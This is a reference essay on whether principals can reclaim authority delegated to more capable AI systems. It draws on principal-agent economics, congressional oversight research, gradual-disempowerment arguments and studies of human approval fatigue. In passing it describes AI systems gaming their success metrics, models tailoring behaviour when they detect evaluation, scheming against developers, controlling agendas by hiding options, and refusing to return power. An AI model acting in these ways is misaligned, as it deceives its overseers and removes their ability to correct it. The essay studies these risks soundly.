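# Whether Authority Delegated to More Capable Agents, Including AI, Can Be Taken Back

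## What taking back delegated authority involves

Delegation gives one party the power to decide on another's behalf. Voters delegate to legislators, shareholders to directors, and executives to their deputies. Economists and political scientists call the party that grants the power the principal and the one that exercises it the agent, whether they are people, companies or governments. AI systems now fill the agent's role in some work, such as writing and running software. In ride-hailing and logistics, they assign jobs to human workers and set their performance targets. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats delegation to such systems as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of tasks, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

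People disagree about whether a principal can take back authority delegated to a more capable AI system. One view is that such delegation is in effect one-way. Another is that the authority stays recoverable for as long as owners and governments control the law and the means of force. A third is that the principal can recover control by setting one capable system against another. Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "taking back", which covers several outcomes, some far easier to achieve than others.

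### Why principals delegate, and what they lose

Principals usually delegate because the agent knows more, works faster or has more time. An insurer, for example, might let an AI system settle household claims. The system reads every document in seconds and compares each claim with millions of others, which no claims handler could do. The insurer gains speed and perhaps accuracy.

Taking back authority also involves dealing with drift, the gap between what the agent does and what the principal wants. Human agents drift because they have their own interests. In *The Logic of Delegation* (1991), the political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins sorted the resulting problems. According to Wikisum's *Kiewiet and McCubbins*, an unsigned set of graduate-student notes on the book, the principal cannot see everything the agent does or know everything the agent knows, and the agent may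 use its delegated power against the principal.

AI systems can drift without any interest of their own. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current systems arguably have no hidden agenda, but they point to the familiar design faults of developers giving a system an incomplete objective and of a system exploiting a loophole in its measure of success. If the insurer scores its system on how fast it closes claims, the system may pay inflated claims to close them faster.

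Some drift is tolerable. An insurer could reasonably accept a few overpaid claims from a system that handled all the others better than its staff did. Problems arise when drift grows, or when the principal's aims change and the agent does not adjust its conduct.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their model shows how one party can have formal authority while another has real authority.

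A principal and an agent face at least three possible projects, which look identical at the outset. One would bring the principal her highest profit, B. One suits the agent best, perhaps because it means less work or a better career. At least one would hurt the principal badly. Each side can spend effort finding out which project is which, and the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed agent then recommends the project it likes best, from which the principal can expect a fraction α of B. The closer α is to 1, the more closely their preferences agree.

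Suppose the principal keeps the formal right. If she has learned the payoffs, she picks her own favourite and ignores any recommendation she dislikes. If she has learned nothing, she could still refuse the recommendation, but whatever she chose in its place might be the harmful project. So she approves what the agent proposes. The agent then has real authority and no formal authority at all. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

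EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 100, α is 0.6, e is 0.9 and E is 0.3. The principal then makes the choice herself 30% of the time, the agent in effect makes it 63% of the time, and in the remaining 7% neither knows enough to act. Her payoff is 67.8. If she gives the right away irrevocably, she can no longer overrule an informed agent, and at the same levels of effort her payoff falls to eαB + (1 − e)EB, or 57.

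The value of the formal right to the principal is the difference between the two payoffs, Ee(1 − α)B, which here is 10.8. Aghion and Tirole point out that who holds the right matters only when both sides know the consequences of the decision. Under the same contract, her right to overrule would be worth 1.8 if her chance of being informed fell from 0.3 to 0.05.

Her ignorance may also be a reasonable choice. In the model, the principal's gain from knowing slightly more is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With the numbers above, each extra percentage point of E is worth 0.46 to her. With an agent that is almost always informed (e of 0.99) and whose preferences nearly match hers (α of 0.95), it is worth 0.06. A better agent therefore gives the principal less reason to stay informed, and her inattention leaves more of the decisions with the agent. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision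 Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, found a related effect when a principal chooses between a human and an AI. A principal who wants the human to keep learning is more likely to let the human decide, even though the AI's choice would be closer to what the principal wants.

If anything, the 1997 model understates how hard it is for a principal to take back authority. It covers a single decision, so it assumes that a principal who paid no attention last year can inform herself this year with the same effort as before. If skill fades with disuse, she will need more effort.

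Aghion and Tirole also describe conditions that shift real authority to the agent while the principal keeps the formal right. The principal may have too many subordinates to watch, the decision may be too urgent to examine properly, or several principals may each leave the checking to the others. The first two conditions are directly relevant to AI systems, which work quickly and in large numbers. Tomašev and colleagues therefore ask how many AI agents one human expert can oversee without tiring or making too many errors.

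Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission to run a command. That figure proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably harmless. In a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, participants blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This decline is stronger evidence, because the testers had the same right to refuse throughout but used it less as the session went on. Users of the agent did reject 39% of the plans it proposed, perhaps because they could judge a plan and had reason to read it. All these figures come from a vendor arguing for replacing permission prompts with an automatic check, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake.

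Many users also give up the approval step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%.

An agent can also steer a decision it never makes. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI decision support. It argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers still approve every decision. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), an approval is real only if the person giving it can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. Much of the human sign-off on AI output would probably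 fail this test.

### Whether the right to recall survives

Aghion and Tirole allow for an irrevocable grant, such as a contract that gives an employee one particular decision outright. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, deny that a firm can make one. On their account, the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so only the top has formal authority, and everyone lower down holds decision rights on loan. The subordinate is protected by a promise, which economists call a relational contract. No court enforces it, and the boss keeps it only while continuing the relationship is worth more to her than breaking the promise.

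If that is right, a boss can always formally take back authority delegated inside a firm, but has to break a promise to do so. A company that uses an AI system seems to be in a similar position, since the system has no contractual rights of its own to assert against the company. But the right to overturn decisions is useful only to the extent that the principal can tell which ones to overturn, and on that point the 1997 model still applies.

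Aghion and Tirole use the term contingent delegation for an arrangement between keeping the right to decide and granting it outright. The agent acts without prior approval, but the principal can review the work afterwards and stop it, at some loss to herself. Their examples are the impeachment of a president, and a takeover or a proxy fight (a contest for shareholders' votes) that removes a company's management. Suppose that reversing a wrong choice recovers 10 in an ordinary matter and 40 in a serious one, but causes a loss of 25 in either case. The principal will then reverse serious mistakes and let ordinary ones stand. A long record of non-intervention is therefore weak evidence that a principal has lost control, since she may have seen the mistakes and judged them too small to justify the loss from reversing them.

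### Three outcomes that pass for the same thing

Reclaiming means regaining real authority over a delegated matter. The insurer could do this by putting its own staff back on claims, moving the claims to a different company's system, or letting its current system settle only claims below a certain sum. Newspapers might report any of these as "taking back control", but they would require very different things of the insurer.

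To resume doing the work itself, the insurer needs staff who can do it quickly and well enough for the business. These staff are also agents and will drift somewhat, but they work under the insurer's direct orders, and the insurer no longer depends on an outside system for the decision. This way of taking back authority depends more than any other on principal competence, meaning the principal's ability to do the delegated work or to judge whether someone else has done it well.

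Switching to a new agent requires only the judging half of that competence and a candidate worth switching to. Competing advisers might supply some of the judgement, as proponents of the rival-agent view hope. After switching, the insurer is exposed to the new system's drift instead of the old one's, and it still depends on a capable agent as much as before.

Narrowing the old agent's powers is often the easiest course. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats authority as specific to actions, so an actor may have permission to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop, reassign or escalate. A principal can withdraw some of these permissions and leave others. But an agent that may only recommend still has real authority if nobody who receives its recommendations can assess them. For example, requiring a person to approve every claim above £5,000 changes little if that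 person approves all of them.

For the same reason, a formal withdrawal of powers, which political scientists call de-delegation, may lead to any of these outcomes or to none. A board can pass a resolution that strips a system of its authority and then keep adopting whatever the system suggests. Conversely, a principal who makes the effort to become informed regains real authority without any formal change.

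Taking back authority is also different from undoing what the agent has already done. Tomašev and colleagues rate tasks by their reversibility, and contrast a drafted email with one already sent, or a flagged database entry with a deleted database. An investor can stop using a trading system and still have to bear the results of trades it has already made.

### When delegation is one-way

Delegation is one-way when the principal has lost effective influence over the delegated matter and has no realistic means of restoring it, even if a legal right to revoke survives. This definition adapts one that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies to humanity as a whole, in which permanent disempowerment requires both the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of realistic ways to restore it. Dependence is not enough, nor is a temporary handover or a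 finite interruption of control. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules and who holds the power.

Anyone who claims that a delegation is permanent must therefore explain why the authority cannot be taken back in any of the available ways. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapsed civilization's failure to recover by a particular date does not show that recovery is impossible, and the same is true of a legislature or firm that has not recovered its authority. Wikisum describes a conventional view that Congress had given away authority it could not take back, and Kiewiet and McCubbins's reply that how Congress delegates matters more than the fact that it delegates.

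Those who claim that a delegation is reversible also have a burden of proof. An intact right of revocation is not enough, since it may be almost useless to a principal who no longer understands the work.

The word "realistic" in the definition is hard to apply. Nearly any delegation can be reversed with enough effort or loss, so whether reversal is realistic depends largely on how much effort or loss it would involve and how that changes with time.

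### A simple cost test

The following test is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and not a published model. Reclaiming pays if

(yearly drift loss − replacement's own drift − replacement's performance gap) × years > switching cost.

The yearly drift loss is the value the principal loses each year to the present agent's drift. The replacement may be the principal itself or a second capable agent, called a rival agent. The replacement's performance gap is how much less value it would produce each year than the present agent, leaving drift aside. The switching cost is the one-off cost of the move. This example assumes a five-year horizon, a drift loss of 10 a year and no discounting. For simplicity, it also assumes that a principal doing its own work has no drift.

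| Case | Replacement's drift | Performance gap | Gain over 5 years | Switching cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, principal does the work | 0 | 2 | 40 | 5 | Yes |
| Late, principal does the work | 0 | 12 | −10 | Any | No |
| Late, rival agent does the work | 3 | 1 | 30 | 20 | Yes |

Early on, the principal's own people are nearly as good as the agent, and taking the work back gains 40 at a cost of 5. Later the gap has widened to 12, because the agent improved, the staff lost their skill, or both. The drift has not changed, but the principal would now lose 2 a year by doing the work itself, even if the switch were free. Switching to a rival agent with a drift of 3 and a gap of 1 would still gain 6 a year, or 30 in total, at a cost of 20.

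The late results are sensitive to the assumptions. Switching to the rival takes more than three years and four months to recover the switching cost, so a manager who expects to leave in three years would not switch. If that cost rose above 30, switching would not be worthwhile over five years either. The test also treats the principal's gap of 12 as fixed. If the staff instead relearned the work in two years and got back to a gap of 2, they would lose 2 a year for two years and then gain 8 a year for three, a net gain of 20. Taking the work back would then be worthwhile at any switching cost below 20. The answer in the late case can therefore reverse depending on whether lost skill returns, and how fast.

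A negative answer does not by itself make a delegation irreversible, because the sum includes only performance and drift, not the value of control for its own sake. A government might accept much worse service for years to stop a foreign company's system from deciding who receives benefits.

The test also assumes that a principal who decides to reclaim authority can enforce the decision. *Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník, 2006) drops that assumption. In its model, the principal can learn what is best and give an order, but only the agent can carry it out, and the main sanction is dismissal. For example, a dean may set teaching standards that tenured professors undermine by applying them half-heartedly, and the dean can hardly dismiss them. The principal's gain from replacing an agent who has proved a bad match is the chance that the successor is a good one, multiplied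 by the return from good work, minus the cost of finding and training the successor. Where that cost is high, the threat of dismissal is not credible, and the agent ends up making the decision even if he knows no more than the principal. In a national survey of American organisations, workers had more autonomy where they were costly to replace and where they had good prospects elsewhere, which fits the model.

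Marino and colleagues reconcile this with Baker and colleagues by distinguishing between types of decision. The idea that a boss can always overturn a subordinate fits fairly well when a decision can take effect without the subordinate's help, as with some promotions, but poorly when the subordinate has to do the work. The insurer can cancel its contract with the system's maker on its own authority, but it may need the maker's cooperation to get ten years of claims records out in a form that another system can read.

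The principal may also miss some or all of the drift. If the true loss is 10 a year and the principal sees only 3 of it, the apparent gain from taking authority back early falls from 40 to 5. That is no more than the switching cost, so the principal leaves things as they are. By the time the rest of the loss comes to light, the performance gap may have reached 12. This is most likely to happen with tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as open-ended research, because checking them takes costly expert labour. Tomašev and colleagues' remark about hidden agendas is more reassuring than their account of recent experiments, in which frontier language models in controlled settings detected that they were being evaluated and tailored their behaviour to it. A principal who measures drift by testing the agent may therefore get too low a figure.

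## The case that delegation to more capable AI is one-way

People who hold the one-way view expect firms, governments and individuals to hand over decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a good reason, until they can neither do without the systems nor direct them effectively. The argument does not require an AI system to seize power. An older version of it concerns civil servants.

### Weber's experts and masters

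The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Economy and Society* (1922) that a political master facing trained officials is like a dilettante facing an expert. He thought this was as true of parliaments and presidents as of kings, and even of a public with the right to remove its officials. Officials know the files and procedures, and they increase their advantage by keeping that knowledge secret. Weber gave the example of Frederick the Great of Prussia, who had full formal authority but whose decrees on abolishing serfdom came to nothing because his officials ignored them as the passing notions of an amateur.

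Dismissing officials would do little to take back authority from them, because in Weber's account a modern administration divides its work among specialists whom the public cannot easily replace. But Weber also observed that the administration will work for anyone who gains control of it, so an occupying army need only change the people at the top. His account therefore only partly supports the one-way view, since it explains why a society cannot do without its experts but also implies that control over them can change hands fairly easily. Whether it extends to agents far more intelligent than their masters is a separate dispute.

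### From competition to dependence

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues made a broader argument about AI, which they called gradual disempowerment. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. An employer has to treat workers well enough to keep them, and a government funded by taxes on wages cannot ignore wage earners for long. Once AI does the same work better or more cheaply, competition pushes employers and governments to use it. They then need people less, so strikes and resignations have less effect. According to the summary in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), people lose the ability to keep these systems in line with human values as their own role in them shrinks.

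Sharma and colleagues expect an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans in those teams mostly pass on the AI's judgement, and the teams still win business because they are faster, important work would depart from human values before any firm had removed its staff.

Unlike Weber's argument, this one does not require any principal to lose control of its own agent. Suppose each of ten insurers gains 4 units a year by giving its claims to an AI system, but each handover costs every insurer 1 unit a year because it shrinks the pool of trained claims handlers that all ten rely on for disputed cases. When all ten have delegated, each is 6 units a year worse off than if none had. Every insurer can still cancel its contract, but none has a reason to do so alone, because it would give up 4 units and save only 1, leaving it another 3 units worse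 off.

A regulator could order all ten to withdraw together, which is one reason defenders of ownership and law are more optimistic. But because economic power shapes political decisions, Kulveit and colleagues expect people who lose their economic leverage to lose political influence too, which may make it harder for them to get such an order made.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the standpoint of national security. It argues that firms that refuse to let AI guide decisions fall behind those that accept it. AI-run operations then set the pace of business, and only more AI can keep up, so delegation spreads from email and administration to whole departments and supply chains. The paper calls the result irreversible entanglement, in which essential infrastructure and markets depend on AI, people have lost the skill to take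 back command, and halting the systems would cut off livelihoods. It compares this to a power grid, which a country could shut down only by doing itself immense harm. Governments would be in the same position with automated defence, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it.

Their claim is about the damage that using the off switch would do, and they do not deny that one exists. Elsewhere they argue that states can sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres, so they evidently think the machines could still be destroyed. But if a government could destroy them only by ruining its own economy, it would have no realistic way to take back the authority it had delegated, and the delegation would be one-way in the full sense.

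The power grid is an awkward comparison for them, though. No modern country can give up electricity, yet countries do regulate the companies that supply it, and sometimes replace them. Entanglement of this kind would rule out a return to human labour, but it would not obviously stop a principal from replacing one AI system with another or narrowing what a system may decide. To rule those out, Hendrycks and colleagues would need a further reason, for example that all the available systems drift in the same direction. Their passage on entanglement also gives no figures for the losses from switching off or for how fast they rise.

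### Why lost skill might not come back

Two recent models give reasons to think that people could fail to recover skills they stop using. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) treats a good decision as a combination of general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who make the effort to learn also add to the shared knowledge. An AI agent that gives good advice removes much of their reason to make that effort, so the shared knowledge shrinks for everyone.

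According to the MIT Stone Center, which issued the working paper, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off because the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better advice. The model can also have a tipping point, because the stock of shared knowledge must stay above a critical level and only continued human learning sustains it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a single principal has less reason to stay informed as her agent improves. Here the same thing happens to a whole community, and each person who stops learning leaves the others slightly worse off.

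Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model skill more directly, with one variable for human capability and another for delegation. They assume that people learn by practising, forget what they do not use, and need some existing capability to learn. They calibrated the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and found a critical threshold for what they call irreversible dependency.

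This result probably depends heavily on the assumption that learning requires existing capability. Under that assumption, people with little skill left relearn slowly, and people with none never relearn. The assumption cannot be literally true, since somebody once worked out how to fly an aircraft without an instructor, but it is more plausible over the five or ten years that an airline or a hospital might have for recovery. Calibrating the model to known cases does not settle the question, because a model can fit those cases well and still be wrong about a threshold that nobody has yet crossed.

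### The RAND model of groups that decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research organisation RAND, try to make the loss of control measurable. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

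A committee of five that decides by majority vote is an example, though not one of theirs. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is entirely human, and the three remaining people must all agree to carry a decision without an AI's vote. If AI systems take a third seat, no all-human coalition is left, and the three AI systems can carry any decision by themselves, although two people still vote.

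Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose agency. In what they call human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in the decision. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. Both happen to the committee in the example. In the third, agenda control, people could keep all five seats while an AI system chose which options they saw. The members would not know about the options it had left out, and counting seats would not reveal the change.

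In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This precisely describes concentrated power, but it does not by itself show that people could never recover their authority. A human junta would also meet the definition, and the rules that make a coalition decisive can change, as they do when a country adopts a new constitution.

The claim that the loss would last therefore needs separate support. Boudreaux gives three reasons to think it would in an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). The AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back, and they might not. People might lack the skill to take over even if they had the opportunity. Removing AI systems from so many decision-making structures would also be costly and complex.

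The argument about consent applies only after AI systems have gained control, so it cannot explain how they would gain it. An insurer, for example, does not need its claims system's permission to cancel the contract. The arguments from skill and cost apply much earlier, to ordinary firms and public offices, and do not depend on the AI systems wanting to keep power. They are therefore the more useful parts of Boudreaux's case, and the ones that existing evidence can support or weaken.

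Boudreaux also suggests warning signs, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks a system covers. The override rate is hard to interpret because it would fall if people stopped thinking about the recommendations or if the recommendations got better.

### What users hand over to a chatbot

Sharma and colleagues provide measurements, though of individuals rather than institutions. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from none to severe for three dangers: that the user would form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make decisions that ought to express the user's own values. The researchers call these dangers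 disempowerment potential, because a transcript seldom reveals what a user values or does afterwards. In a check against human raters, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe danger of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe danger of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

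Some users asked for the exact wording of messages to a partner and appeared to send it unchanged, and a few came back to say they immediately regretted it. The researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. Most users who adopted a distorted belief showed no regret and kept believing it. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret a decision later may never tell the chatbot.

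Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations on which users had left feedback. Moderate or severe potential became more common in these between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This lends some support to the one-way view, because a company that trains its systems on short-term approval may be encouraging users to hand over more of their judgement. But the researchers do not know what caused the rise, which may reflect a change in who leaves feedback.

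The study examines single conversations, so it cannot show whether someone who relied on Claude for months could stop. It also cannot show that any firm or government has lost authority. Unlike lone users, institutions have colleagues, written procedures and budgets for checking, but they also have competitors, so the result for them could differ in either direction. Sharma and colleagues also do not treat every lost skill as a loss of power. In their example, a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

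### Claims that evidence can test

Most of the one-way view therefore rests on arguments or results from models, which cover competition that drives people out of institutions, weaker feedback from the public, entanglement and the thresholds in skill. Sharma and colleagues measured reliance among individual users, but mostly as potential harm.

Even good measurements of reliance on AI would not settle whether people can take back the authority they delegate. Sienicki and Sienicki use separate quantities for the influence people have at a given time and the chance that they keep or regain it. Heavy reliance on AI may show that people have little influence now, but the one-way view is a claim about their chance of regaining it. Older kinds of delegation can provide evidence about that chance as well as AI can.

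If Weber's account holds generally, principals who keep their title will find that their orders have little effect. The best evidence comes from cases in which principals still had the right to revoke authority and used it. If agents regularly obeyed in those cases, that would count strongly against the account. Cases in which nobody tried to revoke authority are much weaker evidence.

The view also implies that an organisation cannot rebuild a skill that it has left to others for long enough. An organisation's failure to rebuild a skill would be good evidence for this if it had spent serious money and time trying, but not if it had never tried. A successful rebuild would be the strongest evidence against the view if the last people with the skill had already left.

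Finally, the cost of leaving should grow faster than the expected gain from leaving. If the cost doubled from 20 to 40 while the gain doubled from 30 to 60, the principal would still do better to leave. And if giving up AI altogether became unaffordable but changing suppliers did not, people would depend on AI much as they depend on electricity, but could still choose who supplied it and what it was allowed to decide.

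## The case that owners and governments can still take authority back

People who reject the one-way view generally accept that principals understand little of their agents' work, but doubt that this matters as much as Weber thought. A shareholder in a drug company may know no chemistry and still receive her dividend, and a legislature that could not design a reactor can order a nuclear plant to close. If control over AI works the same way, owners and governments could lose most of their technical understanding of the work and still take back authority over it, because they would keep the profits, the courts and the police.

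### Control through threats and complaints

American political scientists argued over a similar question in the early 1980s. Congress had given federal agencies wide powers and seldom held thorough hearings on how the agencies used those powers. Some scholars took this as a sign that the agencies ran themselves.

An article on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains why a lack of hearings proves little. Hearings take time and staff, so Congress has to ration them. If officials expect punishment for straying from what Congress wants, they will mostly comply, so the more effective this "club behind the door" is, the less often Congress needs to use it. Rare and superficial hearings are therefore consistent with a Congress in full control as well as one that has given up.

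In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, Weingast and Moran (1983) examined whether Congress controls the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the agency acts independently. They added a legislature to an existing economic model of regulation to predict how an agency under congressional control would behave. Broadly, an agency's decisions should change when legislators want something different if Congress controls it, but not if it is independent. They tested the model on the FTC's then-recent record and found substantial evidence of systematic congressional influence.

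In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) asked how legislators who are not watching an agency would know that it had strayed. They contrasted "police patrols", in which Congress inspects an agency's work, with "fire alarms", in which it relies on affected people to complain. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year and 40 of them go against what Congress wants. A patrol that reads 50 decisions at random will find two of the 40 on average. If the people affected complain about half of the 40, Congress hears of 20 without inspecting anything.

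An insurer could only partly supervise its claims system this way. Policyholders will complain if the system wrongly rejects their claims but not if it overpays them, and the drift in the earlier example was overpaying claims to close them faster. Fire alarms work where drift harms someone who notices the harm and can report it.

The political scientist Terry Moe attacked both the logic and the evidence of this school. According to *Moe*, an unsigned set of notes on his critique, he objected that its theories assume congressional control and then illustrate how it might work, which shows that control is possible but gives no reason to expect it. He also thought the school neglected other institutions that influence agencies. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that individual legislators must still decide to step in when an alarm sounds, and that researchers knew far less about those decisions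 than about formal oversight mechanisms. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, trace the dispute to rival assumptions. Some scholars assume that experts will systematically mislead legislators, and others that oversight is enough to restrain them.

On the whole, the evidence suggests that principals keep some real control. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed for it. This refutes the claim that a principal without expertise must be powerless, but it does not establish how much control survives when the gap in expertise is far larger.

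A threat also works only if its target has something to lose. A hearing can deter officials, who care about their budgets and careers, but not an AI system with no interests of its own. The company that supplies the system does fear losing contracts, and it can retrain or withdraw the system. Threats therefore control AI mainly through the supplier, and they would fail if the supplier could not correct the system either.

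### Owners of systems that own nothing

Principals also have an advantage over AI systems that they never had over civil servants, who earn salaries, vote and may run for office. An AI system has no vote, and because it has no property, whatever it earns belongs to its owner, whom a government can tax.

A comment on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, sets out what this argument has to assume. The comment replies to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind much of the one-way view. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger probably wrote the comment, though the evidence is indirect. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another reader names Roger and Ryan Greenblatt as critics who see a real problem but not an existential threat in itself.

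The first assumption is that developers can easily stop their systems from lying outrageously or tampering with measurements if they want to. The second is that no powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, until it is fairly confident that they share human values. AI-run firms might have the legal status of companies, but people would own the surplus. The third is that no war breaks out that could destroy humanity or consume all its resources.

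If all three conditions hold, Roger expects owners to stay aware of what their systems do and be able to redirect them, and politicians to be able to change any system with obviously bad results. But he agrees that a society that lost one of these conditions, especially the first, would find it hard to restore. He therefore thinks authority can be taken back up to a point, and his rough estimates suggest that a society could reach that point. He gave perhaps a 20% chance that AI able to replace people would scheme, meaning that it would secretly work against its developers, and perhaps a 10% chance of serious lying even if it did not scheme. Together these imply about a 28% chance that the first condition fails.

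One of the paper's authors replied that people could lose a great deal of power even if all three assumptions roughly held. Businesses do much of their harm by ruthlessly pursuing a target, without outright lies. He agreed that the law would probably deny AI systems strong rights, but expected competition to lead people to let them make decisions in practice. He added that he had little idea what the companies he owned shares in were doing. If a chief executive finds her company doing something harmful that all its competitors also do, she cannot end the harm by closing a department.

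Roger answered that shareholders in general still get most of what they want from companies they do not understand. This seems right about money, but receiving the proceeds of a decision is different from having real authority over it. An investor whose fund performs well may still be unable to change how the companies in it behave in other respects.

### Why capital may not be enough

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, uses the history of the landed aristocracy to counter the ownership argument. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held almost all the capital and ran the political system, so they seemed well placed to own the factories and railways too. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost most or all of their influence, in many countries without violence.

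Part of Millidge's explanation is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Growth went mainly to new firms in new sectors, many of which funded their expansion from their own profits and needed little outside investment. Landowners could not have bought a share of everything, just as no index fund today covers every start-up. They also could not capture an industrialist's whole profit through rent because, unlike him, they did not know how productive a factory would be on a given site.

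Even small losses of this kind compound. If the original owners' share of the economy shrinks by 1% with each round of growth, it halves in about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks they probably keep less than half of the new value in practice. If their share halved each round, they would hold about 3% after five rounds. They could still be much richer than before, because 3% of an economy that has grown a hundredfold is three times the original economy.

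However, the arithmetic does not show where the leaked value goes. The aristocrats lost ground to industrialists, who could own property. If AI systems cannot own property, whatever one owner fails to capture goes to another person or company, and the total held by humans does not fall. Millidge has in mind independent AI agents that accumulate capital, and he concedes that developers have little direct economic reason to build them. Some LessWrong readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* doubted that concession because an agent that can pursue long-term goals is worth more to an employer.

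Millidge's final reason applies even if AI systems own nothing. Managers know far more about a company than its investors do and care more about it, so ownership usually protects investors against the worst abuses but gives them little say beyond that. He expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that are faster and cleverer than the owners. People could then become unable in practice to take control back, even while they still legally owned everything. This is the strongest part of his case, and it applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to a whole economy.

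Other readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. One reply was that this average counts only surviving families, leaving out the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Inherited wealth without political power also fits Millidge's account, since he expects most people to live better than they do now but lose control.

Ownership may also protect only a few people. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, noted that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, while an American could not do so through an ordinary retirement account. He thinks that under full automation a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a static society with a permanent ruling caste. The ownership argument therefore supports the claim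 that some people could take authority back from AI systems, but people without capital would depend on governments to do it for them.

### Whether aligned AI would remove the problem

Several critics think the real issue is whether AI systems are "aligned", meaning that they faithfully serve their principals. One reader of Millidge's essay pointed out that the aristocrats would have fared differently if the share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them had matched their share of the capital.

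Tom Davidson develops this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. People would own the capital, and AI systems would invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, a government could tax those at more than 50%. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and each could ask a truthful and extremely capable adviser whether they were about to lose power under current policy. Davidson finds it hard to see why they would not then coordinate to prevent that. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

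In reply, Kulveit agrees that the problem largely disappears if "aligned" means that a system would carry out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. He thinks the problem remains if the word means that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts tolerably well. He also asks whom a government's systems would serve. Systems loyal to a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Systems loyal to the state as an institution could leave its human leaders rubber-stamping decisions, as British officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who has little say over them.

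Davidson asked in return why leaders would not see this coming and adjust the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's declared purposes, such as protecting its people. Neither question got a full answer. Kulveit and Davidson also disagreed about property rights. Kulveit thinks these would depend more heavily on the state once people stopped earning wages, while Davidson replied that property rights already depend on the state completely. A defender of Kulveit's position answered that wages matter because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may not be able to.

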